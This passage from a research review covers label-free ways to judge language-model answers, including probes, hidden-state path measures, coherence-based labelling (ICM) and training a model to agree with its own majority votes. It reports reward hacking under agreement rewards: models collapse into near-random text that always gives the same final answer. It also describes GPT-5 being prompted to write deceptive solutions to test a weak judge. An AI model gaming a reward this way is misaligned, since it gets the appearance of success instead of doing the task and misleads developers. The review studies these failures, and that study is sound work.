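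Methods that don't use labels did much worse in the same study. LLM-Check, which scores how unusual the activations for a whole answer are, had an AUROC of at most 0.53 on GPT-2-Large, compared with 0.79 for the labelled averages. Cho and colleagues tried eight layers, reported the best and reversed the sign of the score, so LLM-Check was close to chance even with some help from labels. However, it was designed for free-form text, not short supplied answers. Five simpler label-free measures, such as the overall size of the activations, had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.62.

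CCS was more uneven, scoring 0.54 on the small GPT-2, 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, where a probe trained with labels scored 0.92. In the larger models, truth seems to be one of the most prominent differences between the internal states for the two statements in each of these pairs. Someone without labels couldn't tell whether CCS had worked as well as it did on Mistral-7B or as poorly as it did on GPT-2.

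### How hidden states move during reasoning

The studies above use activations from a single point. A reasoning model's activations trace a path as it writes thousands of tokens. Several studies from 2026 examine whether paths that lead to correct answers differ in shape from those that lead to wrong ones.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far the activations move from one token to the next. Their score, StALT, is the average over all tokens t of

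Σ w(t, l) × ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖,

where h(t, l) is the activation of layer l at token t, the bars denote distance, and the sum runs over the layers. The weights w add up to 1 and favour layers that change the activation most at that token. In reasoning models, correct answers tend to have higher scores.

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the number of tokens can serve as a much simpler measure. The table gives the AUROC of StALT and then that of the token count, with shorter answers ranked higher.

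| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro, outside science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (not a reasoning model) | 0.56, 0.79 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.48, 0.69 |

StALT has a small advantage over counting tokens on Qwen3-8B, but counting tokens works better on GPT-OSS-20B in all three columns. On MATH-500, StALT still separated Qwen3-4B's correct answers from its incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so it measures more than length. However, counting tokens doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

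Furuya and Tanimura designed StALT, which they call label-free, after comparing correct and incorrect runs of a small Qwen3 model. Computing the score requires no labels, but they used labels to choose what to measure and to establish that a higher value is better. That helps explain why it works best on the Qwen3 family. A version with the roles of tokens and layers swapped scored 0.40 on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 on GPQA for GPT-OSS-20B, where it beat the standard version. StALT also can't show whether a model has improved. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while StALT fell steadily.

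*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACED, which measures the overall path of a model's internal states as it reasons. It divides the distance between the start and end of the path by the number of tokens, and measures how sharply the path turns. Correct reasoning tends to go further per token and turn less. Across four models and six benchmarks, TRACED's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, usually a little above that of ordinary labelled probes. TRACED uses labelled chains of reasoning to choose the directions in which it measures the path and to fit the classifier, and needs about 400 of them for stable results. Two earlier path measures that use no labels usually scored lower. One fell to 0.31 on a test of social reasoning, which means it tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones.

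Length complicates this result as well. For incorrect chains, distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, as it does in a random walk. The score divides distance by the number of tokens, so an incorrect chain four times as long gets about half the score, even if its errors are no worse. TRACED still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on one model within groups of problems that take similar numbers of steps, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) argues that such measurements mean little without a correction for length. After the correction, the clearest effect of reasoning training was in competitive programming, where models took more direct paths on harder problems. A direct path can therefore indicate a hard problem, which a model is less likely to solve, as well as sound reasoning.

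Difficulty may also explain why the signal appears early. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) trained a supervised classifier on the shapes of paths from three models. Its AUROC on unseen questions was 0.85 to 0.90 for whole responses and 0.77 to 0.88 for the first fifth. But there were only 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions the responses were all right or all wrong, so the results are weak evidence that the classifier can choose among answers to the same question. It may mostly have learned to recognise questions the model can solve, which is useful for deciding what to check first.

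An early signal can also help a model change its approach mid-task. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), failed attempts at multi-turn tasks tended to reverse direction and settle too soon. Using these signs to decide when a model should reason more raised its success rate on τ-Bench from 24.1% to 39.6% and cut token use by 11.2%. Such a trigger needs a threshold, and setting it by comparing past successes and failures uses labels.

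### What hidden states add to the output

Most studies report how well hidden states alone predict errors, or compare them with a weak alternative. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined signals from the output into one strong predictor. Adding hidden states to it then raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Much of what a probe detects in hidden states therefore seems to be available from the output already, which fits the near-ties Cho and colleagues found on three of their four datasets.

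Hidden states would need to add the most when a model repeats the same error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Detecting errors from hidden states works best when the wrong answer has little connection to the question. It is less reliable when the error comes from the same recall process as a correct answer, and such errors are more common on popular topics. When a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, its hidden states may therefore look much as they would if it had named a capital correctly.

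The AUROC of 0.93 on TruthfulQA seems to contradict this, since misconceptions are typical errors of recall. Cho and colleagues, however, trained their probe on labelled misconceptions and ran the models on finished answers. The probe may have learned what the misconceptions in that dataset have in common rather than what makes an answer false. Its poor results on other datasets support this explanation.

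## Sets of labels chosen because they cohere

Votes, confidence scores and probes assess answers to one question at a time. Another way to judge answers without an answer key is to take hundreds of questions together and look for the set of answers that fit one another best. Philosophers have long asked whether such a set is more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes coherentism as the view that a belief is justified by cohering with other beliefs. Defenders compare this to a trial, where several testimonies can together support a verdict that none could support alone.

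### Does coherence make beliefs likelier to be true?

One standard objection to coherentism, the isolation objection, is that coherence only concerns how beliefs relate to one another, so it is unclear why it should reveal anything about the world. Another, the alternative systems objection, is that any coherent set of beliefs is contradicted by other sets that are just as coherent. For example, the prosecution and the defence may give contradictory accounts of an evening that are both perfectly coherent, but at most one of them is true. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Coherence then strengthens beliefs that already have a little support, a position called weak foundationalism.

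Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Suppose a detective believes that John was at the scene of a robbery and that John deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. Adding the belief that John owns the type of gun the robber used makes the set more coherent. But if the first two beliefs have a 60% chance of both being true, the chance that all three are true is at most 60%. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts that Klein and Warfield prove this. But the proof compares a smaller set with a larger one, so it doesn't settle which of two complete sets of answers to the same questions is more likely to be true.

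A result about witnesses bears on that more directly. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider n sources that each report one claim. Each report depends only on whether that claim is true. The reliability r is 0 if a source is as likely to make the report when the claim is false as when it is true, and 1 if it never makes a false report. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

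a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ).

Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, who had a 10% chance of being guilty beforehand. Then a₀ is 0.1, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 0.9. If r is 0.9, the probability of guilt rises to 92%, and if r is 0.5, it rises to 31%. If r is 0, it stays at 10%, even though the testimonies match. If the second witness only repeats the first, there is just one report, and at r = 0.5 the probability rises to 18% instead of 31%.

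The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed over whether agreeing reports need any credibility of their own. They do need it in this formula. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, writes that several such theorems are usually read the same way, to mean that each report must support the claim by itself before coherence can add anything.

Bovens and Hartmann's main result is that no ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable, other things being equal. They compare two sets of three claims. In both sets, the chance that all three claims are true is 5% beforehand. In set A, the chances that exactly one, two or three claims are false are 30%, 10% and 55%. In set B, they are 20%, 70% and 5%. With reliable sources (r = 0.9), set B ends up more probable, at 65% against 61% for set A. With weaker sources (r = 0.5), set A is more probable,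 at 17% against 15% for set B. So whichever set is considered more coherent, it is less probable at one of these two levels of reliability. Olsson (2005) concludes in *Against Coherence* that philosophers have widely overestimated the value of coherence.

When a language model judges many answers, its judgements are like the testimony of several witnesses, except that they all come from one network trained on one body of text. Their coherence can support their truth only if they already lean towards the truth, and only to the extent that their errors don't share a source.

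### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm that searches for a coherent set of labels. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained as an assistant. Given a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, ICM labels each one True or False based on the model's guesses.

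A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others. This is *mutual predictability*:

P = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ. To compute one term, the software puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability the model gives to yᵢ. If four labels each get a probability of 0.9, P is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If each is a coin toss, P is −2.77.

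Labelling every claim True would also make the labels easy to predict. A second term, I, therefore counts pairs of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. The full score is

U = αP − I,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which makes contradictions cheap. As the formula is written, a contradictory pair counts twice and costs 2 points, as much as one label's probability falling from 0.90 to about 0.86. That may be why they found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, which the algorithm has to repair in a separate step:

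1. Give eight claims random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, labelled or not, and give it the label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the best-scoring pair.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T). T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so harmful changes become rarer.
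5. Repeat from step 2.

Contrast-consistent search can't determine which end of its probe means "true", but ICM can determine which way round its labels should go, because the words "True" and "False" already have meanings for the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of two claims, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, together with their reversals. Labeling the two claims True and their reversals False is logically consistent, and so is the opposite labeling. The first labeling is more predictable to the model because of what it learned in pretraining.

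### Parity with correct labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels or gave them examples with those labels in the prompt, and compared the results with those from reference labels. The table shows accuracy on new items. For CCS, it shows the best result across all layers and both directions of the probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
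| Judging answers on TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from a single human annotator per item, so ICM beat ordinary human labelling there, not an answer key.

The blog posts are the closest of the four to a task that people can't check. Five human annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, well below the model's 80%. Their labels were also perfectly consistent, because anyone who picks one post from each pair obeys the only rule, which is that if post A is more likely than post B to be by a man, B can't be more likely than A. ICM's advantage must therefore have come from what the model had learned about men's and women's writing.

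To find a case where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and asked for the better poem without revealing the preference. ICM did no better than chance, as one should expect, because nothing in the poems or the question indicates what this reader likes. But the search still labels every pair, and the labels may fit together well under the model's own idea of a good poem. An organisation whose definition of a correct answer differs from the model's could likewise get coherent labels that are useless to it.

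Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train the scoring model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to judge right or wrong. Another model graded both assistants, so these results measure that model's approval more than correctness.

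### How much of the gain comes from coherence

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. They measured how much of the gap each method recovers between a model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. If those accuracies are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 65% recovers three quarters of the gap.

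Examples with *random* labels recovered 53–93% of it, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so the examples must have helped in some other way, probably by showing the model what the task is and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of the accuracy with correct labels.

A simple alternative to ICM recovered 83–100%. It uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next and corrects contradictions between rounds, but never computes mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues note that it may increase mutual predictability anyway, because the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones. Matching correct labels on these datasets is therefore easy, and explicitly searching for coherence adds little over methods that need less computation.

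The parity also seems to depend on the training sets being small, at about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the label-free methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small set only brings out what a model already knows, while a model learns something new from a large one, which requires outside labels.

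The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem. Wen and colleagues describe the rule there as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice required two answers to a question to get the same label if they had the same label in the answer key, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidates London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same label in the key. A model that is sure about Rome therefore gets the other three right automatically. Wen and colleagues reran ICM on a copy of the data without labels, but that check wouldn't have caught the leak if the copy kept the grouping. The 90.9% is therefore poor evidence of what ICM can do without any labels.

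Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where no answer key is available.

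### Other features that cohere

All of these datasets favour label-free methods because they contain similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. ICM required too much compute to include, so they used a version of the simpler method instead, which reuses predictions as examples but does not correct contradictions. They also tested CCS, principal component analysis, and probes trained with labels on the easier task of comparing numbers.

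In one test, the model was given two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and had to identify the right one. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorses the answer of a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most results changed by less than five points when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution, and by less than two when they changed its tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

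Labels that follow the professor's endorsements are a practical example of the alternative systems objection. Marking the endorsed solution as correct gives every pair of solutions exactly one winner, so the labels are logically consistent. A model that detects the pattern can also predict each label from the others. The labels are therefore as coherent as the true ones, even though only half of them are correct.

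The cluster normalisation that Laurito and colleagues developed to remove such distractions made no appreciable difference here.

Real text can contain competing features without anyone adding them. The LIAR dataset consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. All but one kind of method did the same when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct; the exception combined many principal-component probes. With the other methods, a user who asked for a fact check would have got statements sorted by political leaning, and nothing in the output would have shown it.

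Some methods also need a balanced mix of true and false claims. CCS and principal component analysis subtract the average activation of all texts that end in "True", and likewise for "False". Suppose one internal value is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If a share q of the claims is correct, the texts ending in "True" have an average of 2q − 1, and the variance left after the subtraction is

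4q(1 − q).

This is 1 if half the claims are correct, 0.36 if 90% are, and 0 if all or none are, in which case the truth should be undetectable.

On GSM8K, this prediction held only when every training solution was correct. Both methods then did much worse at telling correct new solutions from incorrect ones. When every training solution was incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, so some variation related to truth survives the subtraction. People who have no labels don't know which kind of imbalance their training set has.

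For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims that have no correct answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. Their measure is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from within the mathematics half:

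½Var(M) / (½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²),

where M stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political ones, and μ for an average. If mathematics scores are all +1 or −1 and political scores are all 0, the measure is 100%. If the political scores are also +1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%.

Every label-free method and every probe trained on easier labelled questions scored below 60%, even though some of them separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a figure below 60% means the spread of the political scores is more than 80% of the spread of the mathematics scores. A confident score therefore doesn't mean that a question has a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods merely learned to tell the two datasets apart. Scores might be less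 misleading if the questions without correct answers resembled the questions with them.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and mixing label-free training with labels from the easier task. Both methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. The probe results somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because labels helped determine which layer to use and, for the fully label-free probes, which end of the output scale meant "true".

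### When theory predicts success

If so many sets of labels cohere, we need to explain why ICM and related methods ever find the true one. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute this to pretraining. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM uses a closely related measure that conditions each answer on all the others. On this account, the information about truth comes from the model's training text, and the search for coherence only brings it out. In the philosophers' terms, this is weak foundationalism, with pretraining as the source of the initial credibility.

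Their theorems assume some labels. Suppose N randomly chosen questions have trusted answers. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

The logarithm in χ is to base 2, so χ is a negative number of bits, and more coherent sets have a χ closer to zero. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15 percentage points for a set with χ = −20 and 45 points for one with χ = −200. Coherence therefore makes it safer to generalise from labelled questions to unlabelled ones. The theorem provides no estimate of accuracy when there are no labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model can take the place of the labels because it has already learned from them, and they support this with a heuristic argument.

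A further theorem shows that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest for the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generated the true answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. Qiu and colleagues caution that a worst-case guarantee doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in typical cases.

They also address the worry that the method will settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that such sets contradict most of the training text and so have low coherence. They argue that the model doesn't have to be fully truthful, as long as the true set of answers is more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. If it isn't, the method may converge on a coherent but false set.

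That condition is too weak, because the method looks for the *most* coherent set. Suppose a model gives one false set of answers a probability of 20%, the true set 10%, and each of 70 other sets 1%. The true set is far more coherent than the average, but the method would still choose the false set with 20%. A misconception could easily be the most coherent set if it is widespread in the training text and fits with other things people say.

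Even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, the most coherent set of answers may contain fewer correct ones on average than another set. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person has a 30% chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise they put mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries, with a 17.5% chance of each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers and the most likely to be entirely right. But mustard is right for the burger 35% of the time, and ketchup is right for the fries equally often, so answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gets 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for answering "mayonnaise" twice.

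The experiments are mildly encouraging. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 GSM8K questions, then repeatedly answer some of them again with its other answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. In early trials, runs sometimes got stuck on highly coherent but inaccurate answers, so the researchers mixed in answers the model gave without the others in the prompt.

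Answers can also become more coherent in ways unrelated to truth. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis described "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues measured style, not correctness, and call the set-up lightly cherry-picked.

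In one experiment that favours coherence, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and also solutions meant to be incorrect but convincing. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each one alone, but the honest solutions gained more in probability when it read them together. So a judge too weak to follow the mathematics could still detect that the honest solutions fitted together better. But GPT-5 was prompted to deceive, and a model that applies the same wrong method to every problem by mistake might produce solutions that fit together just as well.

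### Coherent labels for plural values

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) separated coherence from accuracy in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They used ICM to infer how particular groups, such as Nigerians or American Republicans, would answer survey questions. They then gave a model the inferred answers as examples in a prompt and asked it to predict the group's views on other questions. On two surveys, these examples worked as well as real majority answers. The model's accuracy was 71.7% with the inferred answers and 71.2% with the real ones on one survey, and 81.9% and 81.0% on the other.

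Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered ICM's labels until they had a set that was just as accurate but much less coherent. On both surveys, accuracy was about eight percentage points higher with examples from the coherent set than with examples from the incoherent one. On one survey, the incoherent examples were no better than no examples. Wen and colleagues had found that coherent labels had the same advantage over equally accurate random labels on their own tasks.

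These results measure how well a model learns from the labels, not whether the labels are true. Both sets contained the same share of correct labels by design, so coherence can't have indicated which set was more accurate. A likely explanation is that a model learns a pattern more easily from labels that follow one. If so, a model should also learn errors more easily from a coherent set of wrong labels than from a scattered one. In this study, "correct" also means the answer that most members of a group gave, and a model can predict that answer without it being true.

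Coherent examples brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the training text represents some populations poorly. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, they added four real survey answers each, on the questions where ICM was least sure, and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy rose for all three, by more than thirty points to 70% for Nigeria, even though the labels became less coherent. The original labels had been more coherent because no outside facts constrained them. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only four answers per country and a single random seed.

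## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself

ICM searches for labels that are coherent according to a model, without changing the model. Developers can instead train a model until its own answers agree. Reinforcement learning makes this easy because it needs only a score for each response. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually comes from an answer key, but when a task is hard to check, it can be based on whether a response agrees with the majority of the model's answers.

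### The training loop

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues developed the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

1. Sample many responses to a question (64 in the main experiments).
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
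4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Sample again from the adjusted model, take a new vote and repeat.

In step 4, a common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If five of ten responses match the majority, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so those five get +1 and the other five get −1. If all ten match, every response gets 0, and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the answer is wrong.

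Questions A and B from the discussion of the jury theorem illustrate the effect of training a model to agree with itself. The model starts with 40% accuracy on both questions. On A, most of its errors repeat the same wrong answer, while on B they are scattered across different answers. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer and reduces the probabilities of the other answers proportionally.

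| Rounds of training | A: agreement | A: accuracy | B: agreement | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 96% | 96% |

The loop pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 100% on both questions, even though that answer is wrong on A. Training improves average accuracy from 40% to 49%. But it also raises average agreement from 45% to 96%, and a developer without labels would see only the rise in agreement.

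### Early gains

The gains in real experiments can be large. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. After training, single responses were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. That can't happen in the table, where each question changes separately. In a real network, all questions share the same weights, so training on one can improve the answer to another.

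Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 26% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right but 36% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were correct. A model that does worse on easier questions may well be failing to finish or to state its answer clearly, and rewarding matching answers would correct that quickly.

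Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call "Lucky Hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer, which serves as the label, was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers differed from the wrong label.

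The 92% makes the rewards look more informative than they were. The model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every response a 0 would have made about 87% of the rewards correct and taught the model nothing. A wrong label also produces fewer correct rewards as agreement rises. Once all the responses to a question match, they all get a 1, which is correct only if the label is.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a harder test: they tested trained models on new questions. At its best, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with itself roughly doubled its accuracy on three held-out competitions. With two of the three training sets, this worked as well as training on true answers.

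### Collapse

The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the agreement reward jumped. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect reward because the final answers always match.

This failure differs from the one on question A, where the model settles on one answer per question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model became nearly unanimous on each, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training on a small set soon stops changing the model, while training on a large supply of new questions keeps rewarding agreement until the model finds a shortcut that works for all of them.

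Training on a small set of questions can still fail when the majority answers are wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, another set of 30 questions. Almost none of the model's majority answers were right. Agreement rose steadily to nearly 1, while accuracy fell to zero. Because accuracy started at only 0.8%, the run is weak evidence that the training destroys ability. It does show very clearly that agreement can become almost complete in a model that gets nothing right.

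Across five models and six benchmarks, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that majority-vote training left accuracy higher than it started in 23 of 30 combinations, left it lower in four, and collapsed in three. Training with a reward for confidence, measured by how concentrated the model's predictions were, left accuracy higher in seven combinations, left it lower in 12, and collapsed in 11.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report worse results for voting. They trained Qwen and Llama models for longer on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only the models specialised in mathematics improved with majority-vote rewards, although Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewards for self-certainty, a confidence score, led to collapse in every setting.

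The two studies' results probably differ because Wang, Wang and colleagues tested models on the questions used for training, whereas Rahman and colleagues used separate ones. A model can get better at giving its majority answers to the questions it was trained on without learning anything that helps with new ones.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

If majority votes are so often wrong, it is puzzling that training on them ever comes close to training on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give the best explanation so far. Their argument is about the whole batch of questions behind each update:

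1. For each question, the rewards determine a direction in which to change the network's weights.
2. Training adds up these directions over many questions and makes a single change to the shared weights.
3. A question's own contribution therefore has little effect on its answer. In the models they measured, it accounted for less than 1% of the change in that question's output.
4. Wrong labels do lasting harm only if their errors push the weights in the same direction.

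The mathematics concerns how arrows add up. If B arrows have length s and an average alignment of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are parallel), the squared length of their sum is

B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Unrelated vectors largely cancel, so the sum of B of them grows with the square root of B. If the vectors are even slightly aligned, their sum eventually grows in proportion to B. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the vectors from true answers had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right. For the errors that voting introduced, the alignment was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

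Suppose all the arrows have length 1 and 40% of the votes are wrong. With 256 questions, unrelated errors add up to about 25% of the length of the correct update. With 10,000 questions, this falls to 4%. If the errors were as aligned with each other as the correct directions are, they would add up to 44% with 256 questions and 40% with 10,000, so a larger batch would hardly help.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates computed from votes with updates computed from true answers, using the same responses, for five models. Two updates from true answers are only partly similar when they come from different questions, with a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction). The update from votes was about as similar to an update from true answers as two updates from true answers were to each other. After they corrected for this sampling noise, the cosine between the two kinds of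 update was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

The researchers then reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Reversing 20% by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A reward for self-certainty had a cosine of 0.90, because it favours confident responses on every question. This may help explain why confidence rewards fail more often than votes.

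There was also direct evidence that training on some questions improves answers to others. The 134 hardest MATH-500 problems were not among the training questions, and the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance of errors in a harsher test. They replaced the true labels on some questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept the labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half were wrong.

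The evidence from Wilson and colleagues has limits, most of which they state themselves. They trained only one model, for 26 steps, and it was a Qwen model, a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Their main comparison also leaves out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on true answers produce no update there, although rewards based on votes often do. Including these questions raised the part of the vote update that pointed in a wrong direction from 43% to 75% of the length of the correct update, but the corrected cosine remained close to 1.

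Training on votes also produced a worse model than training on true answers, even though the updates were similar. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with true answers. Errors from successive steps had a small shared component, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

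The explanation is compatible with collapse. Once a stock answer becomes common, the votes on every question reward it, so the errors no longer cancel. Training repeatedly on the same few questions also lets errors build up. The AIME 2025 run used 24 questions per update and had a budget of 240 passes through the set. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared correct direction began to dominate only when each update used more than about 40 or 50 questions.

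### What agreement means after training

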